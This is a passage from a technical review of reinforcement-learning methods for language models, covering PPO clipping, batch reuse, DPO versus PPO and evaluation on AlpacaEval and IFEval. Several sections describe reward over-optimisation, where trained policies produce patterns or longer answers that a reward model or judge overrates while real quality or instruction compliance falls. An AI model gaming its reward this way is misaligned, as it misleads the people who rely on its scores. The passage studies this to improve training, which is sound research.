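With a single update per batch, clipped and unclipped training have the same gradient, so removing the clip can't show whether clipping prevents instability. Whether a recipe makes only one update per batch can depend on the software. Çağatan and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, two widely used libraries, verl and Hugging Face's TRL, could both make several passes over a batch, but only verl could also split the batch into minibatches and take a gradient step on each.

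With a batch of 512 responses, a minibatch size of 64 and a single pass, verl makes eight updates, and clipping can affect the last seven. TRL would make one update with the whole batch, and clipping would have no effect. A developer who moved a recipe from verl to TRL could therefore see the clip fraction drop to zero without changing the clip range.

Clipping can still affect a single update if the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens, because the ratios then differ from 1 at the start.

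### Using a batch up to sixteen times

Çağatan and colleagues tested how much each batch can be reused before training becomes unstable. They trained six Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems, making 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. They compared GRPO, using a clip range of 0.2, to CFPO, which replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty. Neither method used a KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

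| Model | GRPO, 2 passes | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 16 | CFPO, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50.6% | 55.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 38.0% |
| 3B | 64.2% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 73.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% | 20.6% |
| 1.5B-Instruct | 58.0% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 3B-Instruct | 65.6% | 61.2% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 55.8% |
| 7B-Instruct | 75.0% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% | 75.8% |

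With GRPO, accuracy fell sharply at eight passes in the four smaller models and at sixteen passes in all six. The 7-billion-parameter models may have tolerated more passes because of their size, but they also trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a third of the rate for the others. A lower learning rate makes each pass change the policy less, so the sweep can't separate the effect of size from that of learning rate.

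All of these GRPO runs used clipping, so the sweep shows that ordinary clipping isn't enough when training reuses data heavily. It doesn't show how much sooner an unclipped run would fail. CFPO degraded less on MATH500 but failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model trained with CFPO scored 57% on GSM8K with four passes, 28% with eight and 2% with sixteen.

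How training reuses data also matters. In further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model in verl, GRPO stayed stable during a single pass split into eight minibatches but became unstable at around eight full passes. Splitting a batch uses each response once, while repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction each time. The two effects can add up. GRPO was stable with four passes alone, but it could collapse when the researchers also split the batch into more minibatches.

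The clip fraction rose sharply before training became unstable, so such a rise is a useful warning sign. The KL divergence between successive policies was less informative because it was similar for GRPO and CFPO even when only GRPO failed.

### Collapse at a low learning rate

Qi and colleagues tested training without any limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 1,460 solvable mathematics problems used to test BPCO. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. They chose BF16, a low-precision number format, to make numerical issues easier to see.

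In one set of experiments, training still needed a limit on policy changes at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$, which is common for language models. Training with probability ratios but no clip or mask eventually collapsed, and so did a version that capped the ratio's weight at 3, as CISPO does, without ever removing a token's gradient. DPPO, which removes a token's gradient once its probability has changed too much, reached a nearly perfect reward.

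Training collapsed earlier with the cap than without it. This is surprising, because a cap is usually meant to reduce noise. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly weakens updates to rare tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so biases the gradient against them.

To find the source of the collapse, they started from the unlimited method and added as small a restriction as they could. The mask removed a token's gradient only if the response had scored below average and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5:

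$$M_t=0 \quad\text{if}\quad \hat A_t<0 \;\text{ and }\; \mu_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\ge 0.5,$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generating software gave the token. This mask was enough to stabilise training. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and training still collapsed. Updates beyond the 0.5 threshold never made up more than about 0.5% of the total, and the reward fluctuated more when their share rose. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers likely may damage what it has learned.

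The mask is far looser than PPO's clip. A token's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.45 before the mask stops it, while a clip range of 0.2 stops it at 0.76. Tokens that start below 0.5 never trigger the mask. Any token that does has a ratio of 0.5 or less, so PPO's lower limit would have stopped it too, along with many harmless updates. In this experiment, stability required only a small part of PPO's clipping and no limit on tokens with positive advantages.

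However, large cuts to the probabilities of likely tokens don't always cause a collapse. DeepSeek-R1's reported clip ratio of 10, if it has its usual meaning, set no lower limit on the probability ratio, and its training succeeded with 16 updates per batch. Training can also collapse with ordinary clipping. In Qi and colleagues' larger mathematics runs, CISPO collapsed on one version of a 30-billion-parameter model, and GRPO with DAPO's wider upper limit collapsed on another.

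### Which policy should the limit start from?

The old policy is supposed to be the one that generated the data. In practice, the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same policy because of rounding and small differences in implementation. Developers call this the training-inference mismatch, and it means that either set of probabilities could be used for the old policy.

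As before, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ stands for the probabilities from the generating software. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stand for those that the training software recomputes from the same weights. The full ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first factor is the change from training on the current batch, and the second is the mismatch. Many open-source implementations clip only the first. They can still weight the gradient by the full ratio, so the mismatch affects the size of the update but not whether clipping stops it.

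Suppose the generating software assigns a probability of 0.50 to a token in a bad response, the training software recomputes that probability as 0.42, and a few updates then lower it to 0.34.

| Limit measured from | Ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generating software, 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Recomputed probability, 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The token is beyond both PPO's lower limit of 0.8 and a DPPO threshold of 0.15 when its current probability is compared with the one from the generating software. If the recomputed probability is used instead, the token is within both limits, and training keeps lowering its probability.

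Qi and colleagues tested this choice by taking a stable version of DPPO and measuring its limit from the recomputed probabilities instead of the generating software's. The mismatch grew and training collapsed. The minimal mask failed in the same way after the same change. Both results agree with the theory, in which the error term depends on the distance from the policy that generated the responses. Using the generating software's probabilities also saves a pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues report reduces training computation by about 25%.

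Training can remain stable when the clip uses the recomputed probabilities. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) uses them in a method called MiniRL, and the clip helped keep training stable when an extra procedure made a mixture-of-experts model reuse its earlier choice of experts. However, MiniRL collapsed in Qi and colleagues' test, which was designed to expose numerical problems. The choice of anchor probably matters most when the mismatch is large.

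A third option is to measure the ratio against the frozen reference model, as *Secrets of RLHF* (Zheng et al., 2023) did. This ratio doesn't correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the data, but clipping it limits how far the policy drifts over the whole of training. That may be why the run in that study fluctuated only late in training.

Asynchronous systems complicate the choice further because they keep generating responses while the weights change, so a batch can contain responses from several versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) describes computing each response's ratio relative to the version that generated it and limiting how many versions out of date a response may be. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) warns that the version needed for a clean correction may no longer be available. The generating software can record its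 own probabilities during generation, but recomputing them in the training software requires the old weights.

### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with a standard version of PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The training loss settled and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be correspondingly better. The policy had learned to produce fixed patterns of text that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse.

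They recommend watching three other quantities:

- **KL divergence from the SFT model.** It rose as the policy moved into text unlike the reward model's training data.
- **Response length.** Collapsed models gave longer answers to everything.
- **Perplexity.** This measures how uncertain a model is about the next token: 1 means complete certainty, and 2 means as much uncertainty as a coin toss. It fell as the policy settled into its patterns.

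Response length and perplexity also shifted early in training under every method tested, including those that stayed stable. A change in either is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove that the policy has collapsed.

The study compared several ways to restrain training and found that limiting rewards or advantages helped only for a while. Even with rewards cut off at 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, the warning signs kept rising, so the researchers expected a longer run to collapse. Looser cut-offs led to higher rewards later in training, but human ratings did not improve to match.

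Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long. The entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings and implementation, and it had no clear advantage even when it worked. The researchers therefore recommend the KL penalty.

Limits on rewards and advantages control how strongly training changes a token's probability, while ratio clipping controls when training stops changing it. None of the study's main comparisons removes only the ratio clip, so they don't measure its contribution. However, they show that PPO can still suffer pattern collapse with its standard clipped objective.

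Zheng and colleagues combined the measures that worked best into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and limits the rewards, adds a KL penalty, trains the critic before PPO begins, limits the gradient's norm and keeps only a small store of past responses. It also limits changes in the critic's predictions and mixes in ordinary language-model training. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts, human judges preferred PPO-max's responses to the SFT model's by 44% to 30% for helpfulness and by 62% to 5% for harmlessness; the rest were ties. Because PPO-max makes all these changes at once, its success can't be credited to any one of them.

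### Does the need for a limit grow as data become more off-policy?

The results may differ because clipping matters little when the data come from almost the same policy as the one being trained, and matters more as the two policies diverge. The table arranges the main experiments by the number of updates per batch.

| Experiment | Updates per batch | No limit | Ratio clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
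| *Back to Basics*, RLHF | 2 | Stable, slightly higher reward | Stable |
| *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, mixture of experts | 2 or 4 | Early collapse | Stable when expert choices are reused |
| Qi and colleagues, mathematics | 4 | Collapse | Collapse if measured from recomputed probabilities |
| Çağatan and colleagues, mathematics | 2 or 4 passes | Not tested | Stable |
| Çağatan and colleagues, mathematics | 8 passes | Not tested | Unstable in four of six models |
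| Çağatan and colleagues, mathematics | 16 passes | Not tested | Collapse in all six |

The overall pattern fits, but the first two rows conflict. Both experiments took two updates per batch, but removing the clip caused a collapse in only one of them. Changes in which experts were used don't fully explain the difference, because the mixture-of-experts model collapsed without clipping even when it reused its earlier expert choices. The number of updates per batch is evidently a poor measure of how off-policy the data are.

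Response length may explain part of the difference. In *Back to Basics*, Llama models trained by reinforcement learning wrote between 16 and 62 tokens on average in the dialogue tests, while Qi and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 tokens for a prompt and response together. Small changes at each token add up over a long response, and the worst-case error in Qi and colleagues' theory grows with the square of the response's length. For the same change per token, that error is about 10,000 times as large in a response of 6,000 tokens as in one of 60. The real difference is surely much smaller, but longer responses would still be more prone to instability. The KL penalty in *Back to Basics* could also have helped keep training stable, since Qi and colleagues' objectives had none.

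A more direct measure looks at the importance weights themselves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that the effective sample size predicts when old data will make the gradient too noisy. It is usually defined as

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 100 responses have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 100 and the others have weights of 1, it is about 4, so the batch carries roughly as much information as four responses. The researchers lower the learning rate when this number falls and choose a baseline that minimises the noise. Training then remained stable with data 128 steps old.

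Evidence from limiting advantages, a different kind of clipping, also supports the hypothesis. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a limit of 20, which is almost no limit, did no harm with fresh data, but training that reused old responses from a replay buffer needed a limit of 0.2.

But off-policy training doesn't necessarily need a ratio clip. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) used data 50 steps old to train models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Standard GRPO failed with data this old, and a PPO loss with several recent improvements gave inconsistent results across models. The paper's own losses worked without clipping, importance weights or masks. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) likewise reports an off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. The hypothesis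 therefore holds best for objectives that multiply advantages by probability ratios. As the data get older, these objectives need some way to keep a few extreme updates from dominating, and clipping is one of several options.

It is still unproven that training on preference rewards becomes unstable without clipping. *Back to Basics* removed the clip only where it had little effect. Qi and colleagues also trained two models against a reward model, and DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO did, but both methods limited how far the policy could move. Çağatan and colleagues compared a clipped objective with CFPO's penalty in RLHF, but they also included no run without such a limit. The clipped version's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, even with no KL penalty.

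The mathematics results may not apply to RLHF, where responses are often shorter and a KL penalty usually constrains the policy. A direct test would train against one reward model with a fixed KL penalty, with and without the clip, while increasing the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each version, since a low rate can also limit how much the policy changes. If the hypothesis is right, the two versions should perform similarly at one pass, and the gap between them should widen as the number of passes grows.

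## Do these methods make models better at following instructions?

A stable training run can still produce a model that is no more useful than the one it started from. Researchers measure improvement in two main ways, which often give conflicting results. One is to ask people, or another language model, which of two answers is better. The other is to give the model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and count how often it complies. IFEval is a widely used benchmark of this second kind.

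AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to one that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the same prompt. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled score, which is calculated by fitting a logistic model to the judge's choices, with one term for the difference in length, and then setting that term to zero. Suppose a model's answers would win 38% of the time at equal length, which is log-odds of −0.5. If their extra length adds 1.0, the log-odds become +0.5 and the raw win rate is 62%, but the length-controlled score is still 38%.

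### InstructGPT against GPT-3

The best-known evidence that RLHF helps comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 is a weak baseline, because it was built to continue text and often continues a prompt instead of following it. A well-chosen prefix can make it follow instructions more often, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. The contractors still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the best prefix they found.

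The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

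These comparisons measure the effect of the whole pipeline. A comparison with the SFT model comes closer to measuring the effect of the reinforcement learning stage, and InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. But InstructGPT was trained using the contractors' rankings as well as the demonstrations used for the SFT model, so the 73% combines the effects of extra human data, the reward model, PPO, the KL penalty and the pretraining mix. None of the comparisons removed clipping, so they don't show how much it contributed.

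The training that made contractors prefer InstructGPT's outputs also lowered its scores on some benchmarks, a loss called the alignment tax. Mixing pretraining gradients into the updates reduced this loss on all the affected benchmarks. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but still scored lower on translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Adding the pretraining gradients hardly changed the contractors' preferences, so preference ratings alone would not have revealed the loss or its reduction.

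### How much can the reward model do by itself?

A reward model can improve answers without any reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes several answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 2. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model of the same size.

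Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 5.0 to 20.5 and the IFEval score from 43.4 to 47.1. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 46.0% to 60.5%, whereas training the same model with PPO against the same reward model raised it only to 53.0%.

The best-of-16 test did not change the model's weights, so the gains came entirely from using the reward model to select better answers. Selection requires generating 16 answers for each one used, and PPO's practical advantage is that it builds some of the improvement into the weights. But because simple selection can also produce large gains, a gain over the SFT model is weak evidence for any particular optimiser.

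### PPO against simpler policy gradients

*Back to Basics* compared PPO with simpler methods that used the same reward model. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of Reddit posts against reference summaries, and their dialogue responses against the ones people had preferred in Anthropic's dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, and the average length of its answers in the Llama dialogue test.

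| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length, Llama (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Policy gradient with a critic | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
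| DPO | – | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but PPO generated only one. REINFORCE also generated one response per prompt, and it beat PPO by 3.1 points on summaries, 8.7 on dialogue with Pythia and 23.3 on dialogue with Llama.

The policy gradient with a critic is the stripped-down PPO described earlier, with no clipping or probability ratio and with $\lambda=1$. It beat PPO by 20 points in the Llama test. Removing the clip alone had barely changed the reward, while lowering $\lambda$ from 1 had made it steadily worse, so the gap is probably due more to how PPO estimated its advantages than to clipping.

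PPO's answers in the Llama test averaged 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence, which is very little for an assistant meant to be helpful. Among the five reinforcement learning runs in the table, those with longer average answers always had higher win rates. The longer answers may have been more helpful, or GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length. The study didn't control for length or compare GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. The judging instructions may also have mattered. GPT-4 judged dialogue only on helpfulness, but it judged summaries on precision and concision, and PPO was only slightly behind on summaries.

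Such short answers also suggest that PPO was poorly tuned. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but they used $10^{-6}$ for every method, so the extra value gave RLOO no advantage. However, they reported tuning only the learning rate, and PPO is also sensitive to other settings, including $\lambda$ and those for the critic.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the reward model and reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

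$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss, in which $Z(x)$ cancels, gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

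The training data are fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training makes $y_w$ ten times as likely as under the reference policy and $y_l$ a tenth as likely. The implied difference in reward is $0.1\times(2.3+2.3)=0.46$, which corresponds to a 61% chance that a person prefers $y_w$.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, point out a weakness in this loss. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where the reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The dataset's only comparison is one in which a person preferred the first response to the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b=0$. A policy that writes the third response 90%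 of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first. The loss doesn't push the model towards the third response, but it also doesn't prevent other changes to the shared weights from making that response more likely.

Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the third response would carry an infinite penalty, so the best policy never generates it. In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some responses it hadn't seen, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error. The theoretical argument assumes that PPO perfectly optimises the penalised reward, so it supports the penalty and training on newly generated responses but does not involve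 clipping.

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which ranged from dialogue to programming. They credit PPO's good results to normalising the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy as a moving average of the trained one. Their headline result is on CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, where their 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4% and DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode scored 16.4%. That six-point gap is between different models, so it doesn't measure PPO's lead over DPO.

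Ivison and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training Tülu 2 with PPO and DPO on the same five preference datasets and testing the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The instruction-following score is the average of IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, and the overall score covers six categories.

| Preference data | Instruction following, DPO | Instruction following, PPO | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO |
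|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 46.7 | 47.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.8 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 46.6 | 47.0 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 48.4 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 52.8 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. In instruction following, PPO's average lead was only 0.1 points, and DPO scored higher on two of the datasets. The choice of data made a much larger difference, with DPO scoring 6.2 points higher in instruction following when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF. PPO had a larger lead in a later test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where it scored 56.0 for instruction following and DPO scored 50.4.

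PPO and DPO differed by only 0.1 points on average across the three benchmarks, but PPO did better on judged preference and worse on compliance. It beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval as well. For the three-benchmark average to stay almost level, PPO's IFEval score must have been at least about three points lower than DPO's.

DPO and PPO scored almost the same on Anthropic's data in this study, but in *Back to Basics*, DPO beat PPO by 30 points on Llama with data from the same source. The models and tests differed, but such a large gap in only one implementation probably comes from the settings. The choice of $\lambda$ can't fully explain the gap, because Ivison and colleagues used 0.95 without any such failure.

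Ivison and colleagues set a clip range of 0.2 in the Tülu experiments, but clipping probably had no effect because they took only one gradient step on each batch of 64 responses. Training was unstable when they made several passes over each batch. Their experiments compare learning from new, scored responses with learning from a fixed set of pairs, and provide no evidence about the clipping rule.

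### Replacing the clip in RLHF

Çağatan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clipping and instruction-following. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model twice with RLOO's advantages, once using PPO's clipped objective and once using CFPO's quadratic penalty. Both runs used the same SFT model, reward model, prompts and other settings. The software split each batch into at least eight gradient steps, so clipping could take effect, and the clip fraction rose during training.

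The table gives their results with and without a KL penalty towards the reference policy. Arena-Hard uses difficult user prompts and a judge model. The last column is the average accuracy on six tests of general ability.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipped | 18.2 | 7.3 | 21.8 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
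| Clipped, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 22.1 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 17.1 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 22.5 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The judges strongly preferred all four trained models to the SFT model, but all four followed explicit instructions less often than the SFT model did. IFEval scores fell by 12.6 points with clipping and 4.0 with CFPO. The two methods did about equally well on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

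Answer length explains much of the difference on AlpacaEval. The clipped model's answers grew longer as its reward rose, and controlling for length cut its score from 18.2 to 7.3. CFPO's answers stayed at a steady length during training. Çağatan and colleagues say CFPO's raw and length-controlled scores are consistent, but this overstates the match, because controlling for length still cut its score by about a third.

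The alignment tax, measured relative to the SFT model's average accuracy, was 12–16% with clipping (7.2 to 9.8 points) and 4–5% with CFPO (2.6 to 3.1 points). The clipped model lost most on Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, which test common sense and school science. It lost nothing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 81% with the KL penalty but fell to 68% without it, which accounts for most of the difference between the 12% and 16% taxes.

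These results favour CFPO but don't establish that the shape of the clip caused the damage. CFPO's reward rose more slowly, so the CFPO model may have kept more of its original abilities simply because training had changed it less. A clipped run with a lower learning rate might have done the same. Çağatan and colleagues ran both methods with the default settings of OpenRLHF, a widely used training library, without tuning either. The paper reports a single score for each setting, with no error bars. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

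The KL penalty was also extremely weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. InstructGPT's coefficient was 200 times larger, though the reward models may have had different scales. A normal penalty would have limited the drift in both runs and might have narrowed the gap between them.

### DPPO and GRPO on AlpacaEval

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO, which uses ratio clipping, on their own preference task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method against the same reward model, then tested both versions after 150 steps.

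| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

DPPO scored 80.9, the highest on the benchmark's community leaderboard, but GRPO was only 3.8 points behind after length control. GRPO, which uses ordinary ratio clipping, improved on the starting model by 17.7 points, most of DPPO's 21.5-point gain.

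Both methods shortened the answers, GRPO by 44% and DPPO by 36%, so RLHF doesn't always make models wordier. The starting model already wrote long answers, and its raw score was ten points higher than its length-controlled score. Because GRPO shortened the answers, the raw score understates its progress. The raw score rose by 2.8 points, while the length-controlled score rose by 17.7.

The comparison has the same weakness as the CFPO study, because Qi and colleagues tested models that had made different amounts of progress. At step 150, DPPO's reward was 51.3 and GRPO's was 36.7. More training wouldn't necessarily have helped GRPO catch up, because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. The evaluation measured only judged preference, so it doesn't show whether the DPPO model follows explicit instructions better than the GRPO model.

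### Why judges can prefer answers that break instructions

A reward model gives a whole answer one score, which depends on more than whether the answer follows the instruction. Suppose a user asks for no more than 100 words. A 200-word answer might gain 0.8 for its extra detail and lose 0.5 for exceeding the limit. It would then score 0.3 higher than one that keeps to the limit, and the reward model would predict that a person prefers it 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. A judge that weighs detail and obedience as the reward model does will rate this as an improvement, even though the answers fail IFEval's word-count check.

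The instructions to labellers can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. InstructGPT also did worse when a prompt contained several explicit constraints.

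The gap can widen when the judge and the reward model favor similar responses. Ivison and colleagues trained their best reward models on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the lowest KL penalty coefficient they tried, but weakening the penalty reduced accuracy on mathematics. With longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while IFEval and GSM8K scores dropped.

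Those runs took one gradient step per batch, so clipping is unlikely to have caused the divergence between AlpacaEval and IFEval results. This weakens Çağatan and colleagues' case against clipping, since judged preference and compliance can diverge without it. More likely, any method will reduce compliance if it optimizes the reward model's score hard enough. The clipping rule would then matter mainly because it affects how quickly the policy can change.

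The effect also depends on the starting model. GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, which left InstructGPT much room to improve, and the contractors found that it respected explicit constraints more often. Çağatan and colleagues' Llama model had already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, and CFPO's cautious updates preserved more of that skill. CFPO did worse when they trained Qwen models on mathematics without supervised fine-tuning first. The CFPO models more often left answers unfinished or switched to the wrong language, and they scored lower than the GRPO models on AlpacaEval.

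## Does limiting each update prevent over-optimisation of the reward model?

The pattern collapse in Zheng and colleagues' runs was a case of reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Clipping restrains the policy within each batch, but the limit resets with each new one, so small changes can add up over the hundreds of batches in a training run.

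### How small steps add up

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million under the SFT model, and each batch raises it by 20%, the point at which a clip range of 0.2 removes its gradient. The number of batches it needs to approach certainty is

$$n=\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 1.2}\approx 75.8.$$

After 75 batches its probability is 0.87, and it reaches the maximum on the 76th. A smaller clip range delays this but does not prevent it. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for much longer, using 500 batches, or 256,000 responses.

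| Clip range | Batches needed from one in a million | Batches needed from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 76 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 145 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 284 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 698 | 233 |

These figures show what clipping permits, but real training would rarely match them. A token this rare would probably never appear in 256,000 chances, so updates to other tokens would first have to make it more common. Ratios can also exceed the limit, as they did in the PPO-OR experiments.

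The KL penalty differs because it is measured from a fixed reference policy. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to nearly 1, its log-ratio to the reference policy is 13.8. At InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty subtracts 0.28 from the reward each time the token appears. The penalty therefore discourages the change only if the reward model overrates the token by less than 0.28.

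### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, because asking people to judge every stage of training would be expensive. The gold model's score was treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

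They used two kinds of optimisation, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which Ivison and colleagues tried with $n=16$. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects among the policy's responses, which changes the distribution of responses that users see, so it also has a KL divergence from the original policy. This divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

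$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how much the proxy's errors later reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The PPO formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

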